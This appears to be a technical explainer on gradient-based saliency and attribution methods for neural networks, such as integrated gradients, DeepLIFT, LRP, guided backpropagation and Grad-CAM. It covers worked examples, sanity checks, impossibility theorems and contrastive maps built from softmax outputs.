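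A test on simulated DNA shows why this could matter. Shrikumar and colleagues inserted short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to into 200-letter sequences, and trained a network to detect, among other things, whether both patterns were present. In sequences that contained both, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the rescale rule sometimes gave no positive score to a clear TAL1 pattern. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. On MNIST, RevealCancel was also best at choosing which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. Integrated gradients did about as well there as gradient times input, which Shrikumar and colleagues take as a sign that saturation is uncommon on MNIST.

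### When the two methods disagree

Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT's rescale rule as a fast approximation of integrated gradients. It uses the average slope of each activation function in place of the average gradient of the whole network. In their tests the two methods usually agreed closely, especially on simple models. The following values, all with a baseline of zero, show where they agree and where they differ:

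| Function | Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT, rescale rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (1, 1) |

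The functions in the third and fourth rows come from Sundararajan and colleagues. Given the same input, they always produce the same output, but DeepLIFT gives them different attributions because their hidden units differ. Sundararajan and colleagues object that training could end with either version of a network for reasons that have nothing to do with its behaviour. The objection is convincing if the explanation is meant to describe how the output depends on the input. It matters less to someone who wants to know how a particular set of units produced the output.

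The last row, which Ancona and colleagues use as an example, shows a more serious problem. The output is 1, but DeepLIFT's scores add up to 2. Each factor rises from 0 to 1, and the backward pass scores each rise as if the other factor had been 1 throughout. Integrated gradients accounts for both factors rising together. Recurrent networks multiply values in their gates, and Ancona and colleagues found that this form of DeepLIFT failed to produce meaningful results there.

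### The choice of baseline

Both methods leave the choice of baseline to the user. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with an output near zero and no signal, such as a black image. A near-zero output is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope could be altered slightly to score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then partly describe the microscope. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a word vector of all zeros, which matches no real word. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA, they used either the average frequency of each letter or several shuffled copies of the sequence.

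Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, show that an apparently neutral choice can easily go wrong. They trained a network on MNIST with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, making black −1 and white 0, and changed the first-layer biases to compensate. The two networks had the same weights, outputs, input gradients and accuracy (98.3%).

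Gradient times input nevertheless produced different maps for the two networks, and so did integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. Suppose the input is a single white pixel, x = 1, and the output is 2x, so gradient times input gives 2. After the shift, the pixel value is u = x − 1 = 0 and the same output is 2u + 2, so gradient times input gives 0. Integrated gradients changes because a baseline of zero represents a black pixel before the shift and a white pixel after it.

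Integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks when the baseline was a black image in each encoding. Kindermans and colleagues then added a picture of a checkered box to every input and again adjusted the biases. This time, the two networks' maps differed for every integrated gradients baseline they tried, and the checkered box appeared in the explanation of a digit.

If the baseline shifts with the data, the map stays the same, because x − x′ and the gradients along the path don't change. In the checkered encoding, the counterpart of the original black image is the checkered box. The test therefore shows that the attributions depend on what the baseline represents, not that the averaging is wrong. A user who doesn't know how the data were prepared may misjudge what the baseline represents. Kindermans and colleagues add that such mistakes are harder to notice in audio and text,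 where people can't check the map by eye.

### Plateaus and flat paths

The average also includes gradients from the plateau, where the network is saturated. Miglani and colleagues split the path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise. In Inception-v3, the attributions from the plateau were about 2.5 times as large overall as those from the rise, but positive and negative scores cancelled, so they added up to only a tenth of the change in the logit. The complete map was also more similar to the plateau's map (0.88) than to the rise's map (0.63), on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

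This seems to contradict the fireboat example, where the large gradients came early. The difference probably comes from the choice of output. The blog differentiates the softmax probability, whose gradients shrink wherever the model is confident, while Miglani and colleagues differentiate the logit.

They propose Split IG, which stops the integral where the plateau begins. To compare rankings, they deleted the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels and measured the gap between the effects. For Inception-v3, the gap was 0.284 with Split IG, 0.249 with the full path and 0.157 with the plateau alone, and the order was the same for two other networks. A drawback of Split IG is that its attributions add up to only 90% of the change.

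The function can also be flat along the entire path. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* gives the example of ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) with baseline (−1, −1) and input (0, 0). The unit is off along the whole path, so integrated gradients gives both features zero, even though raising x1 to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. The paper counts this as a failure of integrated gradients.

However, zero is a correct account of the change from the baseline, because the output is 0 at both ends and neither feature affected it anywhere in between. The point (2.1, 0) lies outside the comparison the user asked for.

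The function (x1 − x2)² is a harder case. Its gradient is zero everywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both features again get a score of zero, although removing either one changes the output. Any complete method that treats the two features equally must give the same answer, because two equal scores that add up to 0 must both be 0. Zero is still correct as each feature's share of the change, but a user would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores x1.

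### Attributions and slopes can point in different directions

A continuous ReLU network can reproduce the example in which Srinivas and Fleuret found a reversed ranking:

f = x1 + 3·x2 + 2·ReLU(x1 − 1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 1)

Integrated gradients again credits x1 with 10 and x2 with 6 at (4, 4), gives each 4 at (2, 2), and ranks x2 above x1 at (1.5, 1.5), although x1 has the steeper slope at all three points. In this version, the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, so setting x1 to 0 at (4, 4) lowers the output by exactly 10, and setting x2 to 0 lowers it by exactly 6. The attributions correctly measure the effect of removing a feature, but they don't reliably show which feature would have more effect if it changed slightly.

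Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this observation into a general theorem about every method that is complete and linear. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over the orders in which features can be added.

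A single feature is enough to show the idea. Take baseline 0 and input x = 2, and compare two models:

A(x) = 0.5·x

B(x) = 2·x − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

As x increases from 0 to 2, model A's output rises steadily to 1, while model B's climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then falls back to 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in both. But at x = 2 the slope is 0.5 in A and −1 in B. A user who increased x because its attribution is positive would raise A's output but lower B's.

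The reverse can also happen. If we replace A below x = 1 with a line that falls from 5 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 1, nothing changes near x = 2, but the attribution drops from 1 to −4.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as running a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses about how the model behaves near x, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls, and must choose between them from the attribution alone. The choice may be randomized. They judge the test by how often it answers "falls" when the output does fall, and how often it answers "falls" when the output rises. Each rate is the worst case over all models that fit the corresponding hypothesis.

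By the theorem, the rate of correct "falls" answers can never be higher than the rate of false ones. For example, models A and B have identical attributions, so any rule the user applies to the attributions gives the answer "falls" equally often for both models. Tossing a coin without looking at the model would do just as well, with both rates at 50%.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary within some region around x and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that region. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour under consideration with straight pieces further away, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size. Bilodeau and colleagues can then build a model with any chosen behaviour near x and any chosen attribution by bending the function between x and the baseline. Their models depend on only one feature, and linearity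 reduces a problem with many features to the one-feature case above.

The theorem applies to two practical tasks. In algorithmic recourse, a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, such as income, to get a better decision. In the search for spurious features, a developer wants to know whether the model's output depends at all on something like a watermark on an X-ray. In both tasks, attributions from a complete and linear method are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

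The plain gradient does better if the changes are small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can then be used to determine without error whether the output responds to a feature by more than a set amount, while complete and linear methods are still not guaranteed to beat random guessing. In the example, the gradient gives the correct slopes of 0.5 and −1. But it still misses the effect of removing x from the clipped function.

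### How much the worst case matters

The theorem requires a test to work for every model in a rich class, so a method could fail that requirement and still be useful for the networks that training tends to produce. For linear models, the attributions reveal the slopes completely. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection with a result about averages and with experiments.

The result about averages concerns models of the form a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from the standard normal distribution. According to this result, if the average of xⁿ over the baseline inputs is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. For n = 2 and baseline inputs with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. However, the stated condition seems too weak to guarantee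 this, because with a single baseline input of 0.866, whose square is also 0.75, the signs differ only about 1% of the time. How often the signs differ depends heavily on how far the baseline is from the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets (the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each, they trained ten networks from different random starts and examined 20 test examples. Average accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%, apart from the abalone networks, which predict a number. To measure the network's actual behaviour, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 copies altered this way. They then checked whether the attributions could predict if raising or lowering the feature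 gave a higher average output, and if the output varied unusually strongly.

Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the images, every method was close to random guessing.

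The results on tabular data are the stronger evidence, because the features are individually meaningful and the local methods' results show that the tasks were solvable. The image tests covered ten individual pixels at a time, and a single pixel seldom affects the output much. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives every black pixel a score of zero, so it cannot show which of them the network would react to. Neither set of tests shows how well the methods identify whole regions of a picture.

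### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first state exactly what they want to know and then query the model about it. For example, to find out whether the output reacts to a watermark, a user can randomly change the watermark's pixels many times and check whether the output changes. This works if the function's steepness is limited. If the output changes by a certain amount at one point, it must then also change at nearby points, so enough random samples will reveal the effect.

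They consider a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output can change no faster than its input. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with a probability above 90% and no false alarms, whether changing the pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. Integrated gradients needs at most a few hundred gradient computations for a whole image. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the brute-force version is much better for testing a specific suspicion about a few features than for an open-ended search of a photograph.

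## Methods that change the backward pass

DeepLIFT changes one step of backpropagation. At each activation function, it multiplies by an average slope instead of the slope at the input. Several other methods change the same step, and many produce much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient. Some of these pictures depend very little on which class the network predicted.

### One formula for many methods

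In the backward pass, each unit receives a number R from the layer above. In ordinary backpropagation, R is the derivative of the chosen logit with respect to the unit's output. The unit multiplies R by a factor g and sends the result T down through the weights:

T = g·R

For the plain gradient, g is the slope of the activation function at z, the unit's input in the forward pass. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT's rescale rule and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keep the chain rule and change only g. Nie, Zhang and Patel describe deconvolution and guided backpropagation in much the same way in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018). Excitation pullbacks, proposed in 2025, also fit the formula.

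| Method | Factor g at a ReLU |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 if z > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolution | 1 if R > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 if both z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 |
| LRP, ε-rule | ReLU(z) / z |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | change in ReLU(z) / change in z |
| Excitation pullbacks | a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 with z |

LRP and DeepLIFT also multiply the final result by the input or by its difference from the baseline. When g depends only on the forward pass, the result is still a sum over paths, where each path contributes the product of its weights and its g values. In deconvolution and guided backpropagation, g also depends on R, which already combines many paths, so the result is no longer a sum of separate path contributions.

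### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

In the earlier network f = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.5, the first unit receives R = 2 and the second R = −1. The methods give these results:

| Input | Units that are on | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | both | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 2) | first | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (0.5, 0.2) | second | (−1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

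Deconvolution gives the same result here for every input because it ignores z. In image networks, its result does depend on the input, through max-pooling, a layer that keeps the largest value in each small window and sends the backward signal only to that value's position. Guided backpropagation does use z, but both methods drop the second unit because it lowers the score.

Nie and colleagues compared the maps that three methods produced from a trained VGG-16 for a photograph of a tabby cat. The plain gradient map was very noisy. Guided backpropagation produced a clean drawing of the cat with some of the background removed, and deconvolution produced a similar drawing with an odd texture. When they computed the maps for other, randomly chosen classes, the gradient map changed greatly but the other two hardly changed.

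### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the value of the logit and divides it among the units below, layer by layer. A unit j with relevance r_j gives each unit i below it a share proportional to what i contributed to z_j:

r_i = Σ_j (w_ji·x_i / z_j)·r_j

The ε-rule adds a tiny number ε to the size of the denominator to avoid division by zero. Apart from this, it gives the same scores as gradient times input in a ReLU network. To see why, suppose that each unit's relevance in one layer equals its output f(z_j) times R_j, the logit's derivative with respect to that output. This is true at the logit itself, where the derivative is 1. Putting f(z_j)·R_j in place of r_j gives

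r_i = x_i·Σ_j w_ji·(f(z_j) / z_j)·R_j

For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The sum is therefore the derivative that backpropagation computes for x_i, and the same argument works for every layer down to the input. In the example at (2, 1), the ε-rule gives the inputs relevances of 2 and 3.

The argument fails for sigmoid and softplus because f(z)/z no longer equals the slope. The two differ greatly near zero because sigmoid outputs 0.5 at z = 0 and softplus outputs about 0.69. At z = 0.01, the sigmoid's slope is 0.25 but its ratio is about 50, and at z = −0.01 the ratio is about −50. Tanh outputs 0 at z = 0, so its ratio is the average slope between 0 and z and stays between 0 and 1. The huge ratios near zero for sigmoid and softplus may explain why Ancona and colleagues found attributions concentrated on a few features in networks that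 use them.

Other LRP rules treat positive and negative contributions separately. The z⁺-rule divides relevance only among the units that contributed positively, in proportion to their contributions, so no score is negative if the logit is positive. The αβ-rule multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts β times the negative shares, with α − β = 1. The z⁺-rule is the case α = 1, β = 0.

### Grad-CAM

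Grad-CAM leaves the slopes of the ReLUs unchanged. As Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the method runs ordinary backpropagation from the logit but stops at the last convolutional layer. Each filter k in this layer has a map A_k that records how strongly it responded at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the positions in each map to get one weight α_k per filter, and then combines the maps:

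Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σ_k α_k·A_k)

Suppose two filters have responses of (3, 0) and (1, 4) at two positions, and average gradients of 2 and −1. The weighted sum is (5, −4). Grad-CAM's final ReLU turns this into (5, 0), which removes the evidence against the class at the second position.

The Grad-CAM heatmap is a blurry patch over part of the image, because the last convolutional layer has few positions (7 by 7 in ResNet-50). Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this heatmap by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

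### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues explain the clean drawings with a network that has never been trained. It has one convolutional layer of random filters, followed by a layer with random weights that computes the logits. For each small patch of the image, guided backpropagation does the following:

1. The forward ReLU keeps only filters that respond positively to the patch.
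2. The backward ReLU keeps only filters with a positive weight to the chosen logit.
3. The method adds up the remaining filters, each multiplied by its positive weight.

Every remaining filter responded positively to the patch, so it points partly in the patch's direction. The filters' components in all other directions are random, so they cancel when there are enough filters. This leaves a rescaled copy of the patch, and the copies of all the patches together redraw the image. Choosing another class changes which filters pass step 2, but any large random selection has nearly the same average.

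The plain gradient skips step 2, so the filters enter the sum with both positive and negative weights, and their shared direction also cancels. The result is noise, which is a reasonable representation of a network with random weights.

This works only if the filters are small, because larger filters need many more samples to average out. A random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer drawing than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, even though the fully connected network only had to redraw a shrunken copy of the image.

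In a trained network, the filters are no longer random, so some patches disappear from the guided map. Many first-layer filters detect edges, for example, so patches without edges tend to drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. When Nie and colleagues randomised only the fully connected layers of VGG-16, which turn the filters' responses into class scores, the guided map looked almost the same. It also barely changed when an adversarial example made the network label a panda "busby". The guided map looks sharper than the gradient map because it leaves out negative signals, but those signals also help distinguish one class from another.

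### Why rules that keep only positive shares forget the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different reason why LRP's z⁺-rule gives similar maps for every class. The backward pass starts with a vector that selects the class and multiplies it by one matrix per layer. Under the z⁺-rule, these matrices have no negative entries, so each multiplication adds weighted columns together and never subtracts one from another. Repeated multiplication makes the vectors for different classes more and more alike.

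Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other. One class starts with relevance (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After one layer these become (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67), and after five layers they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502). The overall size doesn't matter because software rescales the map, and the two classes get practically the same picture.

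Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of such matrices converges to a matrix that sends every vector in the same direction. The proof requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Convergence across the whole image is slower in convolutional layers because each unit passes relevance only to nearby positions.

Negative entries can prevent this convergence. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) rotates every vector by 45 degrees, so perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular no matter how many times it is applied. But negative entries do not always prevent convergence. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 has negative entries and still converged in the experiments.

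Sixt and colleagues measured convergence by sending two random vectors backwards through VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network and comparing their directions. Similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, for every modified rule they tested except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule that equals gradient times input. The z⁺-rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a single photograph were almost identical.

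DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because its positive and negative signals can feed into each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM also avoid it because they use ordinary derivatives. The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, whose backward ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear, but the method is still insensitive to the class for the reason Nie and colleagues give.

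One proposed fix uses the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. With this fix, randomising the weights of VGG-16 did change the map, but mainly by making some areas brighter or darker. The details within those areas stayed the same.

### Checking a map by randomising the network

A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned, and we can test this without knowing the correct map. Adebayo and colleagues did so in two ways. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

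"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether a method's maps change when the network's weights are randomized, and whether they change when the network is trained on random labels. The first test used an Inception-v3, and both tests used smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps did not change even when all the weights were random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like those from guided backpropagation.

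Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input, but the outline of the object remained visible because both methods multiply by the input. Even random numbers, multiplied by a white digit on a black background, will show the digit. A person could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation, even if the network was trained on random labels.

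Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided maps identical when early layers were randomised. In their own run, the guided map still did not change when only the last layer was randomised, so the method fails even without the bug. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT and the methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to random weights, although the results depended on how the weights were randomised.

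### Objections to the test

Whether a method passes a randomisation check can depend on how one compares the maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite an objection by Sundararajan and Taly that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals after randomisation, but the rank correlation between image patches was negative. For example, the scores (10, 11, 9) and (10, 9, 11) have a cosine similarity of 0.987 because all the entries are large and positive, yet they rank the features in opposite orders.

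Whether a method passes a sanity check can also depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST picture contains only a digit. A random network may also respond to the digit, so a correct map could look the same before and after training. They therefore designed tasks in which the network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso after training, so it passed the check.

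This result is consistent with the analysis by Nie and colleagues. Guided backpropagation shows what the convolutional layers let through, and those layers may have learned to suppress the baboon during training on this task. The method would still be a poor way to find out why a network scored one class above another when both objects matter. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and concluded that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

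Binder and colleagues object to using the test to rank methods. The usual measure, the structural similarity index, compares small areas of two maps and falls when their patterns are unrelated. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would therefore score very well on the test, which favours noisy gradient maps for the same reason.

They also object that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above can't make it matter, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Areas with strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of units outputs 5 each and an equally large group outputs 1 each. With random weights, the weaker group's total contribution is larger in magnitude only about one time in eight. In a ResNet, skip connections carry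 information around the randomised layer, so the logits may hardly change.

Binder and colleagues also compared methods by blurring the 30 highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several LRP variants lowered the network's score more than blurring those chosen by the plain gradient or integrated gradients. This shows that the maps can locate influential regions, but not that they distinguish classes, because blurring the main object would probably lower the score whichever class the map was made for. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurred images are partly implausible inputs, but they consider a network with random layers even further from anything people use.

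They accept that changing the model should change the explanation, but recommend using the test only to show whether a method responds at all. Recent papers mostly follow this advice. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the layer-by-layer test but drops the structural similarity index because of these objections. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as a "complementary diagnostic tool". Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting at least one randomisation check, with separate measures of faithfulness and stability.

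A map that never depends on the model cannot explain it, so in that sense passing the test is necessary, although a single map that stays unchanged may still be correct. Passing is not sufficient, because random noise also passes, as does the plain gradient, which can miss a saturated feature completely.

### Excitation pullbacks

Satkiewicz (2025) introduced the softened ReLU gates in *Tapping into the Black Box* and calls the resulting gradients excitation pullbacks. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń later tested the gates in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*. The factor g is sigmoid(z/0.3), which is 0.5 at the threshold, 0.73 at z = 0.3 and 0.27 at z = −0.3. The method also softens max-pooling, sending the signal to every position in the window, with more going to larger values. Unlike the z⁺-rule and guided backpropagation, it keeps negative weights and negative signals.

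The justification starts from the fact that a ReLU network's output is a sum over active paths. If each image had a fixed set of active paths, training would only have to adjust the weights on a fixed list of features, one per path. The network would then be linear in those features, although still highly non-linear in the pixels.

Satkiewicz hypothesizes that a stable selection of paths through strongly activated units emerges for each image early in training, and that the actual on/off patterns stay correlated with it from then on. On this view, plain gradients are noisy because a hard gate treats a barely active unit like a strongly active one, and a soft gate estimates the stable selection better.

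The first paper's evidence consists of pictures from three trained networks, ResNet-50, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121. Excitation pullbacks looked much cleaner than plain gradients and highlighted similar features in all three. Satkiewicz also changed photographs of five kinds of object, including churches and golf balls, by taking a few steps along the pullback for each class. These changes showed recognisable features of the target class, whereas changes along the plain gradient were barely discernible. The same setting worked for all three networks, but good pictures were harder to get with a newer set of ResNet-50 weights.

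One objection is that attractive pictures have misled people before, as those from guided backpropagation did. Satkiewicz replies that the case for faithfulness rests on the theory of the hidden linear model, and that the pictures depend on both the image and the target class after only a few simple steps. The dependence on class answers part of the objection, because guided backpropagation lacks it. The theory is less reassuring, since it depends on the hypothesis. All the experiments used already trained networks, so they cannot show whether a stable selection of paths emerged early in training.

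Satkiewicz and two co-authors later added numerical tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For a VGG network, the average similarity between the maps for the actual class and a random class was 0.064, close to the plain gradient's 0.053, so the maps still depended on the class. The correlation between the scores and the effect of removing pixels rose from 0.46 for the plain gradient to 0.61 with soft gates. On a vision transformer, the same correlation rose only from 0.105 to 0.119, and another measure of faithfulness fell slightly. These results support soft gates as a practical improvement for some ReLU networks, but soft gates could reduce noise even without a hidden linear model.

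## Why the gradient of one class score need not describe the choice between classes

Most saliency maps are computed from the logit of a single class, but a classifier chooses by comparing classes. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A feature that raises every logit by the same amount therefore has no effect on the classifier's choice, even if it dominates the gradient of each logit.

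### The same decisions with different gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from a simple identity. Take any function g(x) of the input and add it to all the logits. Every term in the softmax formula then gains the factor e^g, which cancels:

e^(S_c + g) / Σ_k e^(S_k + g) = e^(S_c) / Σ_k e^(S_k)

The probabilities stay the same at every input, but the gradient of each logit changes from ∇S_c to ∇S_c + ∇g. Suppose a model tells cats from dogs using two features, and a second model adds g = 5·x2 − 3·x1 to both of its logits:

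| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 3·x1 + x2 | 6·x2 |
| Dog logit | x1 + x2 | −2·x1 + 6·x2 |
| Cat logit minus dog logit | 2·x1 | 2·x1 |
| Probability of "cat" at (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the cat logit | (3, 1) | (0, 6) |

Both models choose between cat and dog by x1 alone. A map of the first model's cat logit ranks x1 above x2, while a map of the second shows x2 as the only feature that matters. A suitable g can give the cat logit any gradient without changing the model's decisions.

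Others had noticed parts of this problem. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out that a unit with the same weight to every class has no effect on the softmax output, and they proposed subtracting the unit's average weight across classes. Simonyan and colleagues deliberately used the logit instead of the probability to generate pictures typical of a class, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. That makes sense for drawing a typical goose, but a fall in the swan score is part of why the network chose "goose" over "swan".

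### Derivatives that the probabilities determine

The simplest remedy is to take the gradient of the difference between two logits. This difference equals log(P_a/P_b), so g cancels, and in the example its gradient is (2, 0) for both models. With more than two classes, the user has to choose which class to compare against.

The gradient of a probability brings in all the classes. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive it with the chain rule:

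∇P_c = P_c·(∇S_c − Σ_k P_k·∇S_k)

Adding ∇g to every logit gradient does not change this gradient, because the probabilities P_k sum to one and so the two extra terms cancel. However, as with the sigmoid, this gradient becomes small when the model is confident.

The log-odds, log(P_c/(1 − P_c)), avoid both faults. They equal S_c − log Σ e^(S_k), where the sum runs over the other classes, and their gradient is

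∇S_c − Σ α_k·∇S_k, where α_k = P_k/(1 − P_c)

The weight α_k is rival class k's share of the probability not assigned to class c. These weights sum to one however small that probability is, so g still cancels, and high confidence in c does not by itself shrink the gradient.

Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.60, "lynx" 0.38 and "bus" 0.02. Fur raises the cat and lynx logits at a rate of 4 each. Ear tufts lower the cat logit at a rate of 1 and raise the lynx logit at a rate of 2. Neither feature affects the bus logit.

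| Quantity differentiated | Fur | Ear tufts |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 4 | −1 |
| Cat logit minus the mean of the other two | 2 | −2 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.05 | −0.70 |
| Log-odds of "cat" | 0.2 | −2.9 |

The cat logit's map would highlight the fur, which hardly helps to tell a cat from a lynx. In the log-odds gradient, lynx gets 95% of the weight among the alternatives to cat, so ear tufts rank first. If the probability of "cat" were 0.9999, with lynx and bus dividing the rest in the same proportion, the log-odds gradient would be the same, but the probability gradient would shrink to (0.00002, −0.00029). A user who wants to know why the network did not answer "bus" should subtract the bus logit from the cat logit instead, and fur would then rightly rank first.

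### Maps of the contrast between classes

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, use the weights α_k to average the whole maps of the other classes, then subtract that average from the map of the class being explained. For Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, the result differs only in scale from the map produced by running the method on the probability instead of the logit.

In one example, a network shown a photograph of a black-footed albatross assigned a probability of 0.221 to the correct species and 0.731 to "northern fulmar". Ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both classes. Wang and Wang blurred everything the albatross map marked as counting against "albatross", which should have raised that class's probability, but it fell to 0.013. When they used the contrastive map to choose what to blur, the probability rose to 0.835.

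Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 on photographs of 200 bird species and selected pictures where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. On average, the second species' share of the top two species' combined probability was 0.288. Blurring everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favouring the second species raised its share to 0.461. Using the contrastive version of Grad-CAM instead raised it to 0.759.

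They also tested nine networks by changing images in small steps along the signs of the gradients. Steps along the logit gradient raised the logit, while steps along the contrastive gradient raised the probability and the accuracy. The second result is nearly true by definition, because a small enough step along the sign of a quantity's gradient always raises that quantity. The blurring test is more informative, although it used only images with two plausible classes, where shared features cause the most trouble.

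Contrastive maps are not better for every purpose. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that plain gradient methods and path methods such as integrated gradients locate objects better when applied to logits than to probabilities. One would expect this if much of an object's area is evidence for several similar classes.

### Altered networks and ordinary ones

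In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered a VGG-19 network by adding the same quantity g to every logit, which left all its probabilities unchanged. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the same irrelevant area for every class, while maps computed from the probabilities still highlighted the object. Someone who saw only the logit maps might suspect that the network had learned a shortcut, such as recognising horses by a watermark, but the alteration had no effect on its predictions. Further training would not correct the maps, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

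Ordinary networks seem to have only a small shared component. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) compared Grad-CAM with a version that subtracts the mean of the other logits, which would remove any shared g. On four networks trained on ImageNet, the mean squared difference between the two maps, each scaled from 0 to 1, was below 0.001.

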